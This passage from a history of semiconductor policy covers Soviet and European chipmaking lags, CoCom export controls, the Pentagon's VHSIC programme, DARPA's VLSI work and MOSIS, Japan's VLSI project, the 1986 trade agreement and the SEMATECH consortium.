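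The main customer was the military. A Military Industrial Commission coordinated the defence ministries, including Shokin's, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence. Soviet weapon designers often used chips that were still in prototype production, whereas American designers usually waited for full production. This got new chips into Soviet weapons sooner, but it probably gave factories little reason to learn to mass-produce them.

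Soviet output was certainly low. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) cites an estimate that companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected from fragmentary information that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. If cumulative output differed by the same ratio, and unit costs fell 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, each Soviet microprocessor would have cost 7 to 18 times as much to make. The actual gap was probably smaller, because experience making other chips also lowers a factory's costs.

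The designs were another sign of poor manufacturing. Many Soviet microprocessors were "bit-slice" devices, which divide the work of one processor among several chips. Smaller chips are less likely to contain a defect, so even a factory with poor processes can produce some that work. Soviet factories used this approach even for types of circuit where Western companies considered it wasteful.

### CoCom

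The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, known as CoCom, in 1949 to agree on which exports to deny the Soviet bloc. By 1982 it had 15 members, including Japan and most of Western Europe. Its rules covered machines and materials as well as finished chips, so Zelenograd had to develop much of what an American factory could buy.

According to a CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), Soviet buyers evaded export controls by setting up dummy companies in the West, which bought chipmaking equipment and shipped it through several countries to hide its destination. The paper that Gates circulated counted more than 2,500 pieces of such equipment acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s.

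Accounts differ on how much this equipment helped. In its 1982 report, the CIA said the equipment enabled the Soviet Union to build a military chip industry quickly. Malashevich and Malashevich write that engineers received only a few samples to study and had to develop and reproduce everything themselves. Each side had some stake in its account, since the CIA was warning about technology leaking and one of the Malasheviches worked for a Zelenograd chipmaker.

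Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence give a better idea of how well the controls worked. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reported in 1987 that 70 percent of the Western items Soviet collectors targeted and obtained were under some form of export control. But the collectors met only about a third of their requirements each year, and they paid at least twice the market price for technology they obtained illegally. The National Academies concluded that controls raised costs and caused delays but rarely stopped a determined buyer completely.

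Export controls on chipmaking machines probably had more effect than controls on finished products. In 1988, a study for the State Department argued that exports of ordinary computers had become impossible to control because so many countries made them, and recommended concentrating on supercomputers and advanced chipmaking systems (Tech Insider, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*). Both are also central to the present controls on China.

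### How far behind?

To measure the lag, the CIA compared the dates when the two countries first delivered civilian products that did the same job. It put the Soviet Union four to six years behind in microprocessors and three to five in memory chips. Some individual microprocessors were at or beyond the top of that range:

| Soviet microprocessor | Date | American counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
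| K1804 | 1981 | AMD 2901 | 6 years |
| K1800 | 1982 | Motorola 10800 | 7 years |
| K1810 | 1983 | Intel 8086 | 6 years |

This method ignores quality and volume, and the CIA thought including them would add at least several years to the lag. But the method could overstate the lag in weapons if the military got the best chips before civilian customers.

Malashevich and Malashevich give a much smaller lag, of zero to three years between 1964 and 1980. They report that Intel brought out a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1974 and the Zelenograd company Angstrem followed in 1975. Intel's 16-kilobit chip came out in 1977 and Angstrem's in early 1978, and both companies had a 64-kilobit chip in 1979.

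The two accounts disagree partly because they date different stages of production. A pilot plant can produce its first working chips long before customers can buy them in quantity. For the 16-kilobit chip, the CIA had a report of adequate supplies in mid-1980, more than two years after Angstrem's date. The CIA thought the 64-kilobit chip had probably reached sample production by the early 1980s, which is compatible with a few working chips in 1979. The Zelenograd dates are therefore believable for the first working chips, but the CIA's are more useful for judging what Soviet industry could supply.

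If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chipmaker five years behind the leader makes chips with between a fifth and a sixth as many transistors. But if the lag stays at five years, the follower's chips are improving as fast as the leader's. For much of the 1960s and 1970s, the Soviet Union kept roughly to the American pace because it was copying American chips. Its progress is therefore not evidence that Soviet policy could have sustained this pace without an American industry to follow.

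Russian and American accounts agree that Soviet chipmaking was falling further behind in the 1980s, but they explain it differently. Malashevich and Malashevich say there was too little money for mass-production factories, so the ministry made Zelenograd's pilot plants do mass production, which left them less capacity to try out new processes. In 1987 the CIA cited an estimate that Soviet chip factories, which had plenty of floor space, could have produced more than ten times as much with American processes and equipment.

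### Western Europe

Western European companies did poorly in chips even though they could buy American equipment and licences and their governments were allies of the United States. According to Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (1999), companies based in Europe had 13 percent of world semiconductor sales in 1978 but only 6 percent of integrated-circuit sales. American companies had 74 percent of the integrated-circuit market.

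In a 1985 passage that Mowery quotes, the economist Franco Malerba compared American and European support. American research funding was much larger, especially in the 1950s. It was also better timed, because the United States was expanding its missile and space programmes in the late 1950s and early 1960s while Britain was retreating from both fields. Malerba also judged American policy more flexible than British policy. American contracts concentrated on development, the work of turning a result into a product, while European contracts leaned more towards research and sent a larger share of the money to government and university laboratories. As a result, most publicly funded projects in Europe had no connection to products that companies planned to sell.

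The government money that reached European companies went mostly to a few large, established ones. Established companies also got most of the research money in the United States, but new companies there could survive on military orders. Europe had no comparable source of demand. West Germany had no significant military demand for chips, and European air forces bought less advanced electronics than the US Air Force did.

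Europe's big electronics companies also had less reason to change. Philips and Siemens were good at making germanium transistors, which suited consumer products better than silicon ones, and were reluctant to give them up in the early 1960s. When they began making integrated circuits in the late 1960s, they typically started with linear circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound, for their own products. The fastest-growing American market, however, was for digital circuits in computers.

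By the mid-1960s, Britain, France and West Germany were trying to build national computer industries, partly to create a market for local chips. They subsidised domestic computer makers and favoured them in public purchasing. But IBM avoided Europe's 17 percent tariff by manufacturing there, and none of its European rivals reached a similar scale. The British and French governments also encouraged mergers among chip and computer companies to create "national champions". The mergers reduced competition between domestic companies but did not protect them from the American subsidiaries already in Europe. Langlois and Steinmueller, following Tilton, judge that the champions were unfit to compete with the Americans.

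### Why they fell behind

Small budgets plausibly explain Europe's weakness in the 1950s, but they explain it less convincingly for the years when integrated circuits were new. Langlois and Steinmueller report that the US government spent $32 million on research and development for integrated circuits between 1959 and 1964, which any large European country could have afforded. The US government also spent about $54 million on buying chips between 1962 and 1964. Europe would have found those purchases much harder to match because it had no programme like Minuteman or Apollo.

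Nobody can make the same comparison for the Soviet Union with much confidence. Electronics (1965) reported that the country's statistical yearbook had no useful figures on electronics and that most of the spending was hidden in the military budget. Zelenograd's size suggests that money was not the main constraint in the early years, though it may have become one later as factories grew more expensive.

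Western Europe could buy from foreign suppliers, so isolation cannot explain its lag. Isolation must have hurt the Soviet Union, but access to foreign equipment would not have solved the whole problem. In the mid-1970s, a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union an entire factory for plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data in magnetically coated wires. The factory, in Yerevan, could make 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's sources blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese machines. One factory is weak evidence, and this one did not make chips, but it shows how poor domestic materials could cancel out the benefit of good foreign equipment.

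The lack of a large commercial market for cheaper, denser chips fits both cases better. Soviet factories had a military customer but no large group of private computer makers demanding such chips every year. European companies had plenty of private customers, but they mostly wanted parts for radios, televisions and industrial equipment. Weak competition also fits both cases. Soviet managers had little to fear from rivals, and government policy in Britain and France reduced the number of domestic competitors.

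Japan caught up without large military orders or many start-ups, which narrows the possible explanations for Europe's lag a little further. It had even less military demand than Europe, and in the early 1960s its companies were even more committed to germanium. Yet by 1989 Japanese companies had 47 percent of the integrated-circuit market, while Europe's share was still only 7 percent. Japan's chipmakers were mostly large electronics companies that competed hard with each other.

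Japan differed from Europe in several ways. Its companies were fierce rivals, but its government also kept American chip factories out until the mid-1970s, and its national telephone company bought from domestic suppliers. With so few countries to compare, it is impossible to say how much each difference mattered. Japan also joined an industry whose first and most expensive chips the American government had already paid for, so its success is poor evidence that private demand alone could have started the industry as early as 1962.

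## 1968–1990: scaling continues as the military becomes a minor customer

By 1968 the American government's share of chip sales had fallen to 37 percent because its demand was growing more slowly than private demand. Its purchases of semiconductor devices of all kinds then fell from $275 million in 1970 to $201 million in 1973, according to Slomovic, while the industry's total shipments rose from $1.3 billion to $3.5 billion. If government orders had been setting the pace of scaling, scaling should have slowed in these years, but it continued.

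Mowery gives shares of American sales for integrated circuits alone. The last column multiplies the government's share by the total.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government | Computers | Industry | Consumer goods | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 44% | 16% | 4% | 149 |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 36% | 30% | 15% | 241 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 15% | 208 |

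The government spent more dollars on chips in 1978 than in 1969, but consumer prices had risen by almost 80 percent, so in real terms it spent about a fifth less. Private purchases grew sevenfold over the same period.

Scaling kept its pace as the military became a minor customer. Intel's memory chips went from 4 kilobits in 1974 to 64 kilobits in 1979, four doublings in five years. The slowdown that Moore forecast in 1975 had technical causes unrelated to who was buying chips. The continued doubling is fairly good evidence that military orders were not setting the pace by the 1970s. It is not evidence about whether they did in 1962, when there were hardly any private buyers who could have replaced the military.

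### The new customers

Computer makers were already the largest group of buyers in 1969, and their purchases roughly quadrupled by 1978. Industrial purchases grew about twelvefold, from $66 million to $780 million, as chips went into process controls, test equipment, office machines and telephone equipment. Purchases for consumer products such as calculators, watches and cars started from almost nothing. These figures leave out chips that companies made for their own use. IBM alone accounted for nearly 15 percent of American production, so the military's true share was even smaller.

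Such customers gained directly from denser chips. Slomovic reproduces a learning curve for memory chips between 1973 and 1978 that shows the price per bit falling 32 percent each time the cumulative number of bits doubled. This is a larger drop than the 20 to 30 percent usual for a whole device, because each new generation also put more bits on a chip.

Chipmakers had to keep introducing new products to stay profitable. A new generation of chips appeared every two or three years, and the first company to sell one could set the standard and charge a high price. Once competitors arrived, the price could fall so far that the first company dropped the product. Intel was known for selling early and leaving when prices fell, and Slomovic found signs both that Intel had planned this and that competition had forced it. Five of the ten largest American makers of integrated circuits in 1975 had not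 been among the ten largest semiconductor companies in 1965.

Component counts may have kept doubling on a fairly regular schedule partly because of a business strategy that the historian Christophe Lécuyer describes in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*. Moore used his law to push engineers at Fairchild and Intel towards new processes and products, to sell chips and to beat rivals. Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment and could not keep up the pace alone, so Moore and his closest colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry. Equipment makers who believed in it had a reason to start work on their next machines before anyone ordered them.

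Lécuyer's account helps explain how an industry could keep to a timetable without one dominant customer. It is less useful for judging whether a different timetable was possible, since Intel could promise only what its engineers and suppliers could deliver.

### Why military chips fell behind

The armed forces had once used the newest chips. By 1980, many of their systems used chips ten or more years behind commercial ones, according to *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office's final report on the programme that the Pentagon set up in response. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a chip ten years behind would have about one thirty-second as many transistors as a new one. The office had some incentive to describe a large gap, but Mowery and Slomovic also report that military chips lagged.

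Part of the problem was technical. Military chips had to work in extreme heat and cold and survive radiation. Manufacturers had to qualify most of them separately, on low-volume production lines, after qualifying the commercial version. Commercial firms also concentrated on memory chips and microprocessors, while the Pentagon most wanted fast signal processors for radar, sonar and electronic warfare.

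The rest of the problem came from how the Pentagon bought weapons. A new system took about ten years to develop, and the services then wanted identical spare parts until it was retired, long after the commercial market had moved on. Programme managers were reluctant to pay for new chips early in development because they could not be sure of future orders, and later in development designing a chip took too long. Some large defence contractors became so frustrated in the 1970s that they built their own chip factories.

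A company that could sell the same memory chip to hundreds of customers had little reason to accept the military's conditions for a tenth of the market. By the mid-1980s the military's share had fallen to about 7 percent.

### VHSIC's aims and contractors

The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme began in March 1980. It was supposed to give weapons designers chips as advanced as commercial ones, as early as commercial customers got them. Norman Augustine, who chaired a Pentagon advisory panel, called VHSIC one of the Defense Department's two or three most important technology programmes when he introduced the Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Task Force on Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* in 1982.

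The Pentagon wanted two new generations of chips. The first would have features as small as 1.25 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres) and run at 25 megahertz, or 25 million clock cycles a second. The second would have 0.5-micron features and run at 100 megahertz. The programme compared chips by multiplying the number of logic gates per square centimetre by the clock rate. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation.

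The first target was 5 × 10¹¹ gate-hertz per square centimetre, which at 25 megahertz means 20,000 gates per square centimetre. The second was 10¹³, which at 100 megahertz means 100,000 gates. The second generation therefore had to be five times as dense and four times as fast. Shrinking every line from 1.25 to 0.5 microns makes room for about six times as many gates (2.5² = 6.25), so the density target followed almost directly from the line width.

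The Pentagon preferred to give contracts to weapons makers because it thought they would be more likely to use the results. It encouraged them to team up with chipmakers. Nine companies or teams carried out short planning studies. In May 1981 Honeywell, Hughes Aircraft, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse won contracts worth $167 million for the 1.25-micron generation. TRW worked with Motorola. Westinghouse, which had stopped making integrated circuits in 1969, had bid with National Semiconductor.

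Each contractor could choose its own technology and chips. IBM proposed a single chip, while TRW and Motorola designed 13. The programme required regular meetings, where the contractors described their problems and compared solutions. Alongside the main contracts, it paid for 59 smaller projects in areas such as lithography, materials and design software.

### Cost, delay and yield

The Pentagon originally planned to spend slightly more than $200 million on VHSIC over six years, but the program lasted ten years and cost about $918 million. Congress's auditors reported that the estimated cost rose from $339 million to $781 million between May 1981 and February 1984, and that $340 million of the increase was for improving production and persuading weapons developers to use the chips (GAO, 1985).

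IBM was the only contractor to demonstrate its chips in a working prototype by the May 1984 deadline. By the end of that year, the six contractors had made only about half of their 29 planned chip types, mostly in small quantities. GAO reported initial estimates that fewer than 2 percent of the chips produced would work and that each good one would cost about $5,000. The Pentagon wanted to raise the yield to 10 percent and cut the cost to $500 by 1987. The higher yield would spread the cost of a wafer over five times as many good chips, which by itself would cut the cost of each to about $1,000.

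The Pentagon expected the cost to fall to about $1,500 by 1987 even without the extra subsidies, as the contractors gained experience. By its own figures, most of the fall would have happened anyway. GAO also pointed out that more than a dozen other companies were investing their own money in similar chips.

Yields improved, and by the end of the programme they ranged from under 10 percent for some first-generation chips to over 70 percent for others. Honeywell, IBM and TRW, again with Motorola, went on to the 0.5-micron generation in late 1984. IBM demonstrated working chips in December 1988. A year later TRW showed a "superchip" with about 4 million transistors, more than half of them spares that could replace faulty ones. It measured 1.5 by 1.6 inches and ran at 12 megahertz in the demonstration, far below the target of 100.

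### Keeping the results secret

The armed forces had paid to spread Bell Labs' knowledge of the transistor in the 1950s, but they tried to restrict the technology they funded through VHSIC. Congress wanted the government to control exports of this technology under the rules for weapons, to stop the Soviet Union from copying it. Until then, those rules had covered only chips designed specifically for military use.

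In 1984 the Pentagon's policy staff wanted to classify the whole VHSIC programme, while its research staff thought this would sharply raise costs and cause serious problems for contractors. A compromise issued in 1986 put unclassified VHSIC information under controls similar to those for classified material, but few contracts followed it.

The contractors had joined largely because they hoped to apply what they learned to commercial products. Slomovic puts their own spending at about $300 million in total, though a Honeywell executive, Leonard Weisberg, later said that his company alone had spent that much. The companies wanted to sell VHSIC technology commercially and keep it from rivals, but the Pentagon wanted to share it among defence contractors and keep it out of ordinary commerce. IBM protected itself by mixing VHSIC technology with its own technology, which the Pentagon could not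 force it to share.

By 1990 the programme office no longer thought VHSIC chips needed special controls, because manufacturers in Europe and the western Pacific had comparable technology. The controls had made the programme less attractive to American companies without giving the United States a lasting monopoly.

### Few weapons used the chips

The Defense Science Board had warned in 1982 that the greatest risk was slow or incomplete use of VHSIC technology, according to the Pentagon's reply to GAO. The military services nominated more than 100 systems for subsidies to try out the chips, and the Pentagon approved 38. But few developers would commit to using the chips without a subsidy, and most who took one promised only to compare a VHSIC design with an alternative. GAO advised against spending another $62.2 million on such subsidies, but the Pentagon did not follow the advice, according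 to GAO's records.

In 1988 Slomovic found only one system, the F-111D aircraft, that was receiving new circuit cards with VHSIC chips. Contractors blamed programme managers who did not want to risk untried technology, and the chips still cost more than older ones. Slomovic thinks the government had become more cautious since the 1960s because officials feared budget overruns and bad publicity.

Two years later, the programme office gave a more favourable account. It listed about 27 demonstration projects and expected production of a Navy airborne computer in 1990 and a radar processor for the F-16 fighter in 1991. The new version of the Navy computer needed five chips with 35,000 gates each instead of 13 with 4,000 each, and the cost of its chips fell from $2.55 million to $650,000. Any newer chip would have brought some of that saving.

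### Intel's chip and the case against VHSIC

Intel refused to take part in VHSIC, citing possible security restrictions. In December 1988, when Slomovic was writing, Intel was about to introduce the 80486, a microprocessor with more than a million transistors and 1-micron features. The first VHSIC chip with 1.25-micron features had worked in February 1983, and IBM's 0.5-micron chips were working by the time the 80486 appeared. The VHSIC contractors could print smaller lines than Intel, but they were making small batches for demonstrations, while Intel was preparing a product for the commercial computer market.

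General Electric, which had dropped out after the planning studies, is a closer comparison. It began paying for a similar programme in 1982 and was running about a year behind VHSIC's schedule. If General Electric would have done this without VHSIC, the subsidies gained the contractors roughly a year. However, the VHSIC office says that VHSIC prompted other companies to invest to stay competitive. If General Electric was one of them, the gain was larger.

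People who had run VHSIC thought its effect was much larger. Weisberg, who had helped start the programme while at the Pentagon, estimated that military chips with these line widths became available three to five years sooner. Larry Sumney, its first director, wrote that people had not expected half-micron technology before the end of the century, and partly credited VHSIC for its early arrival. But the same final report says that the Pentagon chose line widths it expected to fall within leading chipmakers' existing development plans, so VHSIC is unlikely to have greatly accelerated commercial scaling.

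Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives, and sees this as a sign of how little influence the government had in a market that commercial buyers dominated. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, says that the programme produced no major advances but encouraged companies to do more long-term research.

In its *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992), the Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices concluded that special defence chips could not equal commercial ones in quality, reliability, performance and cost. It recommended buying nearly all chips from commercial production and joining industry research to steer it towards military needs. It also found that VHSIC had absorbed almost all of the Pentagon's silicon research money. When the programme ended, that support stopped too, except at the Defense Advanced Research Projects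 Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon.

### Engineers and design tools

VHSIC had a stronger effect on how engineers designed chips. Manufacturers were learning to make chips with more transistors than designers could afford to use. Sumney recalled that in 1980 a design cost $100 to $200 per gate. Designing a chip with 20,000 gates could therefore cost $2 million to $4 million and take more than two years.

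The programme paid for VHDL, a common language for describing a chip's structure and behaviour. Engineers could use a VHDL description to simulate the design and find mistakes before paying for masks. They could also use it to prepare tests, or send it to a second manufacturer. The Pentagon began to require VHDL in 1988, and the main professional body for electrical engineers adopted it as a standard.

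The office originally wanted a complete set of design programs, but abandoned the idea because the cost was too high and commercial software was improving quickly. A common language was a better use of public money, since companies that competed to sell design software had less reason to agree on one by themselves. By 1990 some designs cost less than $1 per gate, or under $20,000 for a 20,000-gate chip. Sumney credited VHSIC with a significant part of the improvement, but by no means all.

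The programme also ran more than 40 workshops on applying the technology and more than 35 advanced training sessions. Nobody seems to have measured how much these helped, but engineers could use what they learned on other projects even when the chips found no buyer.

### DARPA's other approach

DARPA's VLSI Project, which began in the 1970s, supported research on computer architecture, chip design and fabrication, much of it in universities. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which means putting very many components on a chip. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox had worked out simplified design rules that a student could learn without knowing every detail of a particular factory's process. These rules let more people design chips and made designs easier to move between factories.

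Students still needed somewhere to have their chips made. A manufacturer has to make a set of masks and process at least one wafer whether the customer wants five chips or 500, so a small experiment cost almost as much to set up as a commercial product. In 1981 DARPA started a service called MOSIS that put several customers' designs on the same wafer. If 25 groups share a run whose masks and wafers cost $50,000, for example, each pays $2,000. Sharing doesn't make the transistors smaller, but in this example it lets a researcher test 25 designs for what one would cost alone. Blessing credits the service with reducing production time as well as cost.

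Better design software complemented cheap fabrication. University groups wrote programs that helped lay out circuits and checked the layouts for errors. Without such tools, each doubling of the transistor count would have made design slower and more expensive. A small team could now design a chip with tens of thousands of transistors, test the finished chip, and correct its mistakes in the next version.

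DARPA also funded work at Berkeley and Stanford on reduced-instruction processors, which carry out a small set of simple instructions quickly. The time a program takes is

time = number of instructions × clock cycles per instruction × length of one cycle

Processors of the 1970s tended to offer many complicated instructions, which kept programs short but often took several cycles each. Suppose a program needs one million such instructions at six cycles each, or six million cycles. A processor with simpler instructions might need 1.3 million of them at only 1.5 cycles each, or just under two million cycles. It would finish about three times as fast at the same clock speed, with transistors of the same size. Simpler control circuits also leave room to keep more data on the chip, where the processor can reach it quickly.

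Slomovic reported in 1988 that reduced-instruction chips could run as much as 1,000 percent faster (which must have been a best case) and that some manufacturers saw them as an alternative to ever-denser chips. Designers could combine the two approaches. Some users had to change their software to use reduced-instruction chips, which slowed adoption.

IBM, which had its own chip factories, had already built an experimental computer along these lines with its own money in the 1970s. University groups had no factories, but DARPA's money and MOSIS let them build and test processors themselves, and they published the results for companies to use.

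## 1976–1997: competition with Japan and the SEMATECH consortium

While the Pentagon was struggling to get VHSIC chips into weapons, American companies were losing much of their commercial market to Japan. Their worst losses were in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. A DRAM chip repeats one simple circuit many thousands of times, which makes faults fairly easy to trace, so companies perfected each new manufacturing process on DRAM before using it for more complicated chips. A company that gave up DRAM therefore lost its usual way of refining new processes as well as the sales.

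### Japan's VLSI project

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and five companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) started a four-year project to develop very-large-scale integration. They expected IBM's next computers to use much denser memory chips than Japan could make. The project cost about ¥70 billion, or roughly $300 million, and the government paid about 40 percent. Its share, around $120 million over four years, was not much more than the Pentagon later gave the American consortium SEMATECH in a single year.

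The companies did most of the work in two groups, with Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi in one and NEC and Toshiba in the other. They also sent about 100 researchers to a joint laboratory in Kawasaki, where engineers from rival firms worked on problems they all expected to face. Three of the laboratory's six sections studied how to print finer lines, mainly with electron beams. These beams can draw very fine patterns, but only slowly, so factories came to use them for making masks and kept printing wafers with light.

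The project also supported better optical machines. In 1978 the camera maker Nikon delivered a prototype stepper, a lithography machine that prints a wafer one small block at a time, and in 1980 it was selling them commercially. Nikon and Canon later displaced the American companies that had led the lithography market.

Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, writes that most observers believed the project had greatly improved Japanese chipmaking. It is hard to tell how much the project itself contributed, because the five companies were investing heavily anyway and Japan's telephone company ran its own research on memory chips. Since the project aimed to match IBM, it is better evidence that public money can help followers catch up than that it can make the leaders go faster. Nikon's steppers did eventually help chipmakers everywhere, including American ones.

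By the end of 1981, Japanese companies were selling about 70 percent of the 64-kilobit DRAM chips on the open market. Their chips were also more reliable. During a deep slump in 1985, Intel and most other American producers stopped making DRAM, though Texas Instruments and Micron continued. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development* dates the loss of America's lead in total semiconductor sales to 1986. The yen's rise of about 40 percent against the dollar that year exaggerated the change by increasing the dollar value of Japanese sales.

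### The 1986 trade agreement

American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. The charge is hard to judge in an industry where unit costs fall steeply as companies gain production experience. A company may sensibly sell below its current cost to increase production and lower that cost sooner, as American companies had also done.

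The United States and Japan signed an agreement in 1986. Howell (2003), a trade lawyer who had represented American chipmakers, writes in *Competing Programs* that it aimed to stop Japanese dumping and open the Japanese market to American chips. The US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company's DRAM, based on that company's costs. A confidential side letter also mentioned a target of 20 percent for the foreign share of Japan's chip market within five years. In April 1987 the United States decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

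DRAM prices normally fell every year, but they levelled off in 1987 and rose in 1988. The 1986 US–Japan semiconductor agreement was only one of the causes. Computer makers were buying more chips after the slump, and chipmakers had built too few factories during it. MITI had also pressed Japanese companies to limit their output to keep prices above the American minimum. Nobody has a precise figure for how much each cause contributed to the rise.

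Computer makers paid the higher prices, and most of the extra money went to Japanese companies because they made most of the chips. Texas Instruments, Micron and new South Korean producers also gained. The agreement probably helped to interrupt the fall in the price per transistor, but it did not stop chipmakers from moving from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips, which had more transistors.

The foreign share of the Japanese market reached 20 percent at the end of 1992, somewhat later than the side letter had envisaged.

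### University research and a change in antitrust law

American companies had already begun to pool some of their research. In 1982 they founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation to fund work on silicon at universities, and chose Larry Sumney, the first director of VHSIC, to run it. The companies supplied most of the money, and DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office and the government's standards institute contributed the rest.

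By early 2000 the corporation had given about $520 million to more than 60 universities, according to Howell. That averages around $29 million a year, a small fraction of the roughly $9 billion a year that American chipmakers were then spending on research. But companies spent most of this on products they meant to sell soon, so the university programme probably mattered more to long-term research than its size suggests.

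Companies that did joint research with competitors risked having antitrust authorities treat it as collusion. Congress reduced that risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, partly because Japan's VLSI project seemed to have worked so well.

### How SEMATECH began

In December 1986 a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board told Congress that the decline of American chipmaking threatened national security. American forces relied on better electronics to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger numbers. The Pentagon bought too few chips to keep a competitive industry alive, so the task force urged it to help chipmakers succeed in the commercial market. This reversed the relationship of the early 1960s, since the Pentagon now hoped a healthy civilian industry would support the military.

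In March 1987, the industry's trade association approved plans for a consortium called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". The Reagan administration at first opposed the idea as inappropriate industrial policy, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress was more worried about losing the industry to Japan, and it authorised funding in December. The Pentagon would contribute up to $100 million a year through DARPA, and the consortium's members would match it.

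SEMATECH's fourteen founding companies had more than 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. Some of them, such as Intel and Texas Instruments, sold most of their chips to others, while IBM and Hewlett-Packard made chips for their own computers. Foreign-owned companies could not join, even if they had American factories. Flamm reports that SEMATECH turned away NEC in 1988, while *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that it turned away Hitachi.

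Each SEMATECH member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5 percent, and one with $3 billion only half a percent. Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller chipmaker, refused to join and became one of the consortium's loudest critics. It also objected that SEMATECH worked on mass-market chips and gave its members first use of results that taxpayers had helped to fund.

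The Pentagon gave SEMATECH grants without the fixed technical targets of VHSIC and let the members choose the research. DARPA's representative sat on the board without a vote. But in the spring of 1988, when the members had still not agreed on a chief executive, DARPA told them to appoint one or lose the money, according to a timeline in Benzmiller's *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (2011). They chose Robert Noyce, who had left Fairchild to help found Intel.

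### From shared processes to better suppliers

SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop manufacturing processes together at a factory in Austin, Texas, and then use them in their own plants. They aimed to reduce line widths in stages from 0.8 to 0.25 microns, which would fit about ten times as many features in the same area.

SEMATECH's plan for its members to share manufacturing methods failed because they competed with each other through those methods. A company with unusually good yields could sell chips for less than its rivals, so it had little reason to explain how it achieved those yields. Mowery writes that SEMATECH was organised in considerable haste and that the planned sharing never happened.

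SEMATECH's members all bought machines and materials from outside suppliers, and none lost an advantage over the others if those machines improved. In 1989 SEMATECH began shifting its money to equipment makers. Its projects with them cost less than $30 million that year and about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. Noyce left the Austin factory partly finished, and SEMATECH dropped a plan to build a new clean room for each generation of chips.

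SEMATECH agreed with suppliers on what a new machine should do, helped pay for its development, and then tested it in Austin. Chipmakers had previously tested new machines separately, so if a thorough test cost $2 million, fourteen companies would spend $28 million to learn much the same thing. Engineers in Austin also found they could test a machine by itself, using computer models of the rest of the production line. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* reports that this took 25 percent less time than running complete wafers and was equally accurate.

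About 220 of SEMATECH's staff were engineers on loan from member companies, usually for six months to two and a half years. They took what they learned back to their companies, though some also brought pet projects to the consortium that had little to do with its plans. By the early 1990s, SEMATECH was holding more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing.

Members were also willing to share information if rivals could not trace it to them. They submitted about 50 measures of factory performance, and SEMATECH sent back the figures without names, so each company could recognise only its own. One company discovered it was paying more for electricity than any other member and negotiated a lower rate.

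At first, a supplier that had developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to chipmakers outside the consortium for a year. Members wanted an advantage in return for their dues, but machine makers need as many customers as possible, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991. Members kept an option to buy six to nine months before everyone else.

The new strategy had critics inside the consortium too. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had abandoned its work on advanced processes and was handing out cash to equipment companies.

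### The steppers that members did not buy

Lithography was SEMATECH's biggest failure. Two American companies, GCA and Perkin-Elmer, had dominated the market until Nikon and Canon overtook them. DARPA and SEMATECH both paid to develop the American companies' new machines. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that these machines became competitive with the Japanese ones, but leading American chipmakers still preferred to buy from Nikon and Canon.

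The chipmakers in SEMATECH had good commercial reasons to prefer Japanese steppers. A stepper that breaks down can stop a whole production line, and chipmakers doubted that the American companies could build enough machines and keep them running. Several also had close relationships with Nikon or Canon that got them the newest machines early, when the chips made on them were most profitable. They even wanted the American technology to go to their Japanese suppliers. SEMATECH's rules gave members the right to buy the American steppers first but did not oblige them to buy any.

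GCA closed after SEMATECH had invested $75 million in it. The Silicon Valley Group, another American equipment maker, bought Perkin-Elmer's lithography business in 1990 but also struggled to find customers. In 1993 it talked to Canon about sharing its technology, and the US government objected. The Dutch company ASML bought the business in 2001.

Without orders, the American companies could not improve their machines through use or earn the money to develop the next ones. DARPA could pay to develop a stepper, but unlike the Air Force with chips, it could not follow up with large orders, because neither it nor the armed forces needed many steppers.

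Benzmiller, who interviewed several of the people involved, concluded that the government got no tangible technological return from SEMATECH. The Pentagon had wanted help with lithography and with specialised chips in small quantities, and the consortium did not concentrate on either. Benzmiller still thinks DARPA's contribution was necessary for the consortium's commercial success. A supporter of the Defense Science Board's argument might reply that the Pentagon had paid for a stronger commercial industry, and that this was its return.

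### The end of federal money

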